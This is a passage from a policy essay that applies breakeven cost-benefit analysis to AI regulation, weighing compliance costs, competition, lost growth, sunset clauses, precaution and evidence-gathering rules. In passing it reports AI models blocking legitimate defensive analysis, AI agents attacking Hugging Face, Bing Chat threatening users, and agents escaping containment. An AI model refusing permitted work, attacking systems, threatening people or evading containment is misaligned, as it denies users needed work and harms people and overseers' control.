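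How much AI development would move abroad depends on the rule. A company that trains its models in another country must still meet a duty on models sold in the United States, unless it gives up its American customers. But it might move to avoid limits on training. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that removing safety oversight to win the AI race does not make a country more secure, and that the national security problems of AI require stronger rules. Security requirements for model weights support his argument most clearly, because they make it harder for a rival country to catch up by theft. Critics have a better case against mandatory delays, because a foreign developer could use the time to catch up.

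### Rules that protect the largest companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for regulation to pace AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would benefit the leading companies, because new companies would struggle to pay for compliance while the leaders could spend less on training without fear that rivals would overtake them. Amodei also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, which the article compares to the industrial cartels of the 1930s. Townhall quotes a former Palantir executive who warns of a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

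The cost of compliance is a weak argument against most of the rules in the table. The International Center for Law & Economics is right that small firms find it harder to absorb the fixed costs of legal review and documentation. But the state laws exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from their most expensive duties. From the New World's *AI 2027* cites Rinehart's figure of up to 1,140 hours per business for the Commerce Department's reporting rule as evidence that such rules hold back start-ups. That figure was the highest of three chatbot estimates. At $150 an hour, it comes to $171,000, a tiny part of the cost of training a model large enough for the rule to cover.

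The other half of the argument, that a coordinated slowdown would weaken competition, is stronger. Suppose a rule lets the leading companies raise prices and improve their products less, so that US consumers lose 1% of the $183 billion a year they gain from chatbots. Much of that $1.83 billion would go to the companies as profit, which counts as a transfer rather than a cost in a cost-benefit analysis. If a quarter of it were lost because people used AI less or got worse products, the cost would be about $460 million a year. Adding this to the cost of a $50 million rule would raise the reduction in the probability of a $100 billion loss needed to break even from 0.05 to 0.51 percentage points.

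Weaker competition could also affect the risk directly. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face used GLM, an open-source Chinese model, to analyze the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work. Restrictions on open models could take tools away from defenders as well as attackers. But companies might take more care if fewer of them were racing each other.

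A company's support for a rule is poor evidence for or against it. The company may want protection from competitors, or it may want the kind of binding promise that makes both companies better off in Laufer's model. An agency would learn more by asking whether the rule limits entry or output, and whether a version that did neither would reduce the risk as much.

### Lost benefits may be as large as the harms

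John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has argued against restricting AI for many years. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he proposed that governments support "friendly" AI to make it more likely to arrive before dangerous kinds. He thought faster progress would also help people analyze the risks of other technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. He considered regulating harmful kinds of AI infeasible, and thought holding AI back would empower the worst nations because modern military power depends on AI.

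A later McGinnis essay, in Awesome Capital's *America's Bet on AI* (2025), adds an economic argument. US government debt is about 120% of GDP and annual deficits are about 6%, and McGinnis argues that neither party will raise taxes or cut spending enough to close the gap. He concludes that only much faster growth can solve the problem, that AI is the most plausible source of that growth, and that regulation is the main obstacle. He does not weigh these gains against the chance of an AI catastrophe.

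If he is right about growth, even a slight slowdown would cost more than any of the compliance in the table. A rule that left a $30 trillion economy 0.01% smaller would cost $3 billion a year. Such a rule could not break even on a $1 billion loss. It would have to reduce the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 3 percentage points, or that of a $13 trillion loss by about 1 in 4,300. If the rule instead lowered the *growth rate* by 0.01 percentage points, lost output would rise from $3 billion in the first year to about $30 billion in the tenth, for a total of $165 billion before discounting.

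The same calculation can start from the benefit and show how large a slowdown a rule can cause and still break even:

tolerable loss of output = (fall in probability × catastrophe loss − compliance cost) / GDP

Suppose a rule costs $50 million and lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cause $13 trillion in losses, the rule can reduce GDP by up to 0.043% and still break even. If the losses would be $100 billion, the limit is about 0.00017%. No economist could detect so small an effect, so no one could prove that the rule had stayed within the limit.

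The size of AI's benefits, or of a possible catastrophe, does not show how much a particular rule would affect either. The Hoover Institution paper estimates that AI currently contributes more than $400 billion to the US economy. An audit would have to destroy about 0.75% of that to cost $3 billion a year. Anyone who expects a loss that large should explain how the audit would cause it, for example by naming the products that would be delayed or never released.

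McGinnis's argument applies better to a pause. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labor could raise growth tenfold or more, so stopping it would prevent nearly all growth. If AI raised US growth from 2% to 20% a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $440 billion in the first year. Even if a catastrophe would cost $13 trillion, the delay would have to lower its probability by 3.4 percentage points to break even. However, AI that could raise growth this much would probably also be more dangerous, so an analyst who uses the higher growth rate should not keep today's baseline risk.

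Growth can also reduce risk. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* quotes a paper suggesting that existential risk rises as countries adopt dangerous technologies, then falls as they become rich enough to put safety ahead of further growth. If so, a slowdown could prolong the dangerous period. Suppose the period would last 20 years with a 1% risk each year, for a total risk of about 18.2%. If a rule cuts the annual risk by 5%, to 0.95%, but makes the period a year longer, the total is still about 18.2%. The argument depends on rich countries spending their money on the right safety measures, and the rules in question may be among those measures.

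### Thresholds that go out of date

The inputs to a breakeven analysis can change before a rule takes effect. Suppose a rule costs $50 million and would remove 10% of the risk of a $100 billion loss. If the probability of that loss is 0.1% this year, the rule is worth $10 million and an agency should reject it. If the probability doubles every year, the rule will be worth $80 million three years later. The rule can also become less effective as developers change their methods, and the agency may not notice either change if the two cancel out.

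Legal definitions also become outdated. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for AI models. Only the category of harm to property or the environment plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face.

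Computing thresholds have a similar problem. Hyperdimensional's *Here's what I think we should do* recommended keeping the federal reporting duty if Trump revoked Biden's order, but raising its computing threshold over time. The policy analyst Dean Ball told Wiblin in an interview that he would rather regulate companies than models above a computing threshold. His view of the danger changed quickly. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then supported SB 53 in 2025 after new "reasoning" models impressed him.

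The usual remedy is to set a date for reviewing the rule. An article in JOLT Digest discusses sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, and sunrise clauses, which delay its start. Another article in JOLT Digest proposes contingent laws, which would automatically impose different requirements depending on what AI does.

Breakeven analysis can help choose the date. If an agency expects a rule to do better than it must, it can calculate how long that margin would last:

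years until review = log(margin) / log(yearly change)

If a rule should achieve four times the reduction it needs to break even, but its effectiveness might halve every year, it would stop breaking even after two years, so the agency should review it by then. A tenfold margin would last a little over three years. Rejected rules also need review dates, since in the first example the agency would be wrong to leave its rejection in place.

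A sunset clause can end a useful rule because legislators are too busy or divided to renew it, and companies may put off expensive security work if they expect the requirement to lapse. An automatic review that leaves the rule in force avoids both problems, but is less likely to remove a bad rule.

### Precaution against the worst case

Some people would rather not weigh costs against an unknown probability. Under the **precautionary principle**, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that experts disagree about the probability, but their argument requires only that the risk is real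 and the possible harm enormous.

Others use the term for a much stricter demand. In AEI's *Regulating AI*, Bronwyn Howell describes the principle as allowing a technology only if someone can guarantee it will do no harm, or if tests show that any harm stays below a set level. An article in Communications of the ACM opposes this kind of precaution because it could deprive people of life-saving benefits. The article recommends "permissionless innovation", in which governments mostly let new technologies proceed and intervene after something goes wrong. This approach works poorly when the first serious harm could be a catastrophe, since there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

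**Maximin**, a precise form of precaution in decision theory, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, but it leads to odd choices about ordinary rules. For example, strict maximin rejects a $25 million audit mandate that would remove 2% of the risk of a $13 trillion catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is. The worst outcome without the mandate is a $13 trillion loss. The catastrophe could still happen with the mandate, and the total loss would then be $25 million larger.

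Only a measure that rules out the catastrophe, such as an effective worldwide ban, improves the worst outcome. But a ban also has a bad worst case, in which people die of diseases that AI would have helped cure, or a country secretly builds the technology. An article in Lawfare argues that regulators should not wait for a precise probability, but grants that rules might still be unjustified if the lost benefits of AI probably outweigh its harms. Regulators would still need rough probabilities to compare the two.

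The milder version of precaution is compatible with breakeven analysis. Under it, an agency can't dismiss a danger just because nobody has measured it. But the agency still has to choose among reports, audits, tests and security standards, which requires some idea of what each one costs and achieves.

### Less proof for rules that gather evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments refuse to require transparency until they have strong evidence of harm, they may never get that evidence, because much of it is inside the companies. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

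The evidence that does become public may also be misleading. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and much of the research is funded or carried out by companies that would have to obey the rules. A good safety record can create false confidence. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the 5% standard used for near misses, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

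They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' past arguments for delay. The comparison explains why a company might exaggerate uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty about AI isn't real. Some of the people they criticize also hold a narrower position. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, calls for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal," which leaves room for a lower standard when a rule is cheap and easy to reverse.

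Weaker evidence can justify a rule if the rule is cheap. To break even, a reporting rule that costs $750,000 a year needs less than a hundredth of the risk reduction that a $100 million security mandate needs. But the reporting rule costs $33 million once staff, leaks and false alarms are included, and it then needs a third of the mandate's risk reduction.

Companies have also become more willing to disclose incidents. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before an event it co-hosted in August. A reporting rule now adds less than it would have when Microsoft kept quiet about Bing Chat, unless companies still choose which failures to announce.

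Gathering evidence can also become a substitute for acting on it. Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws and using what they reveal to write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this approach ostensibly sensible but finds his proposals too mild for the civilizational catastrophe he warns about. Transparency reports are also worth less if the danger may arrive before governments can act on them.

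A lower standard of proof for each rule can also let the total cost grow. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for policies designed to gather evidence. If a separate rule for each goal cost $3 million a year, the 15 rules would cost $45 million a year and would have to lower the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.045 percentage points to break even. A federal agency would also have good reason to combine them into one regulation, because Executive Order 14192 would require it to identify at least 150 existing regulations to repeal if it issued them as 15.
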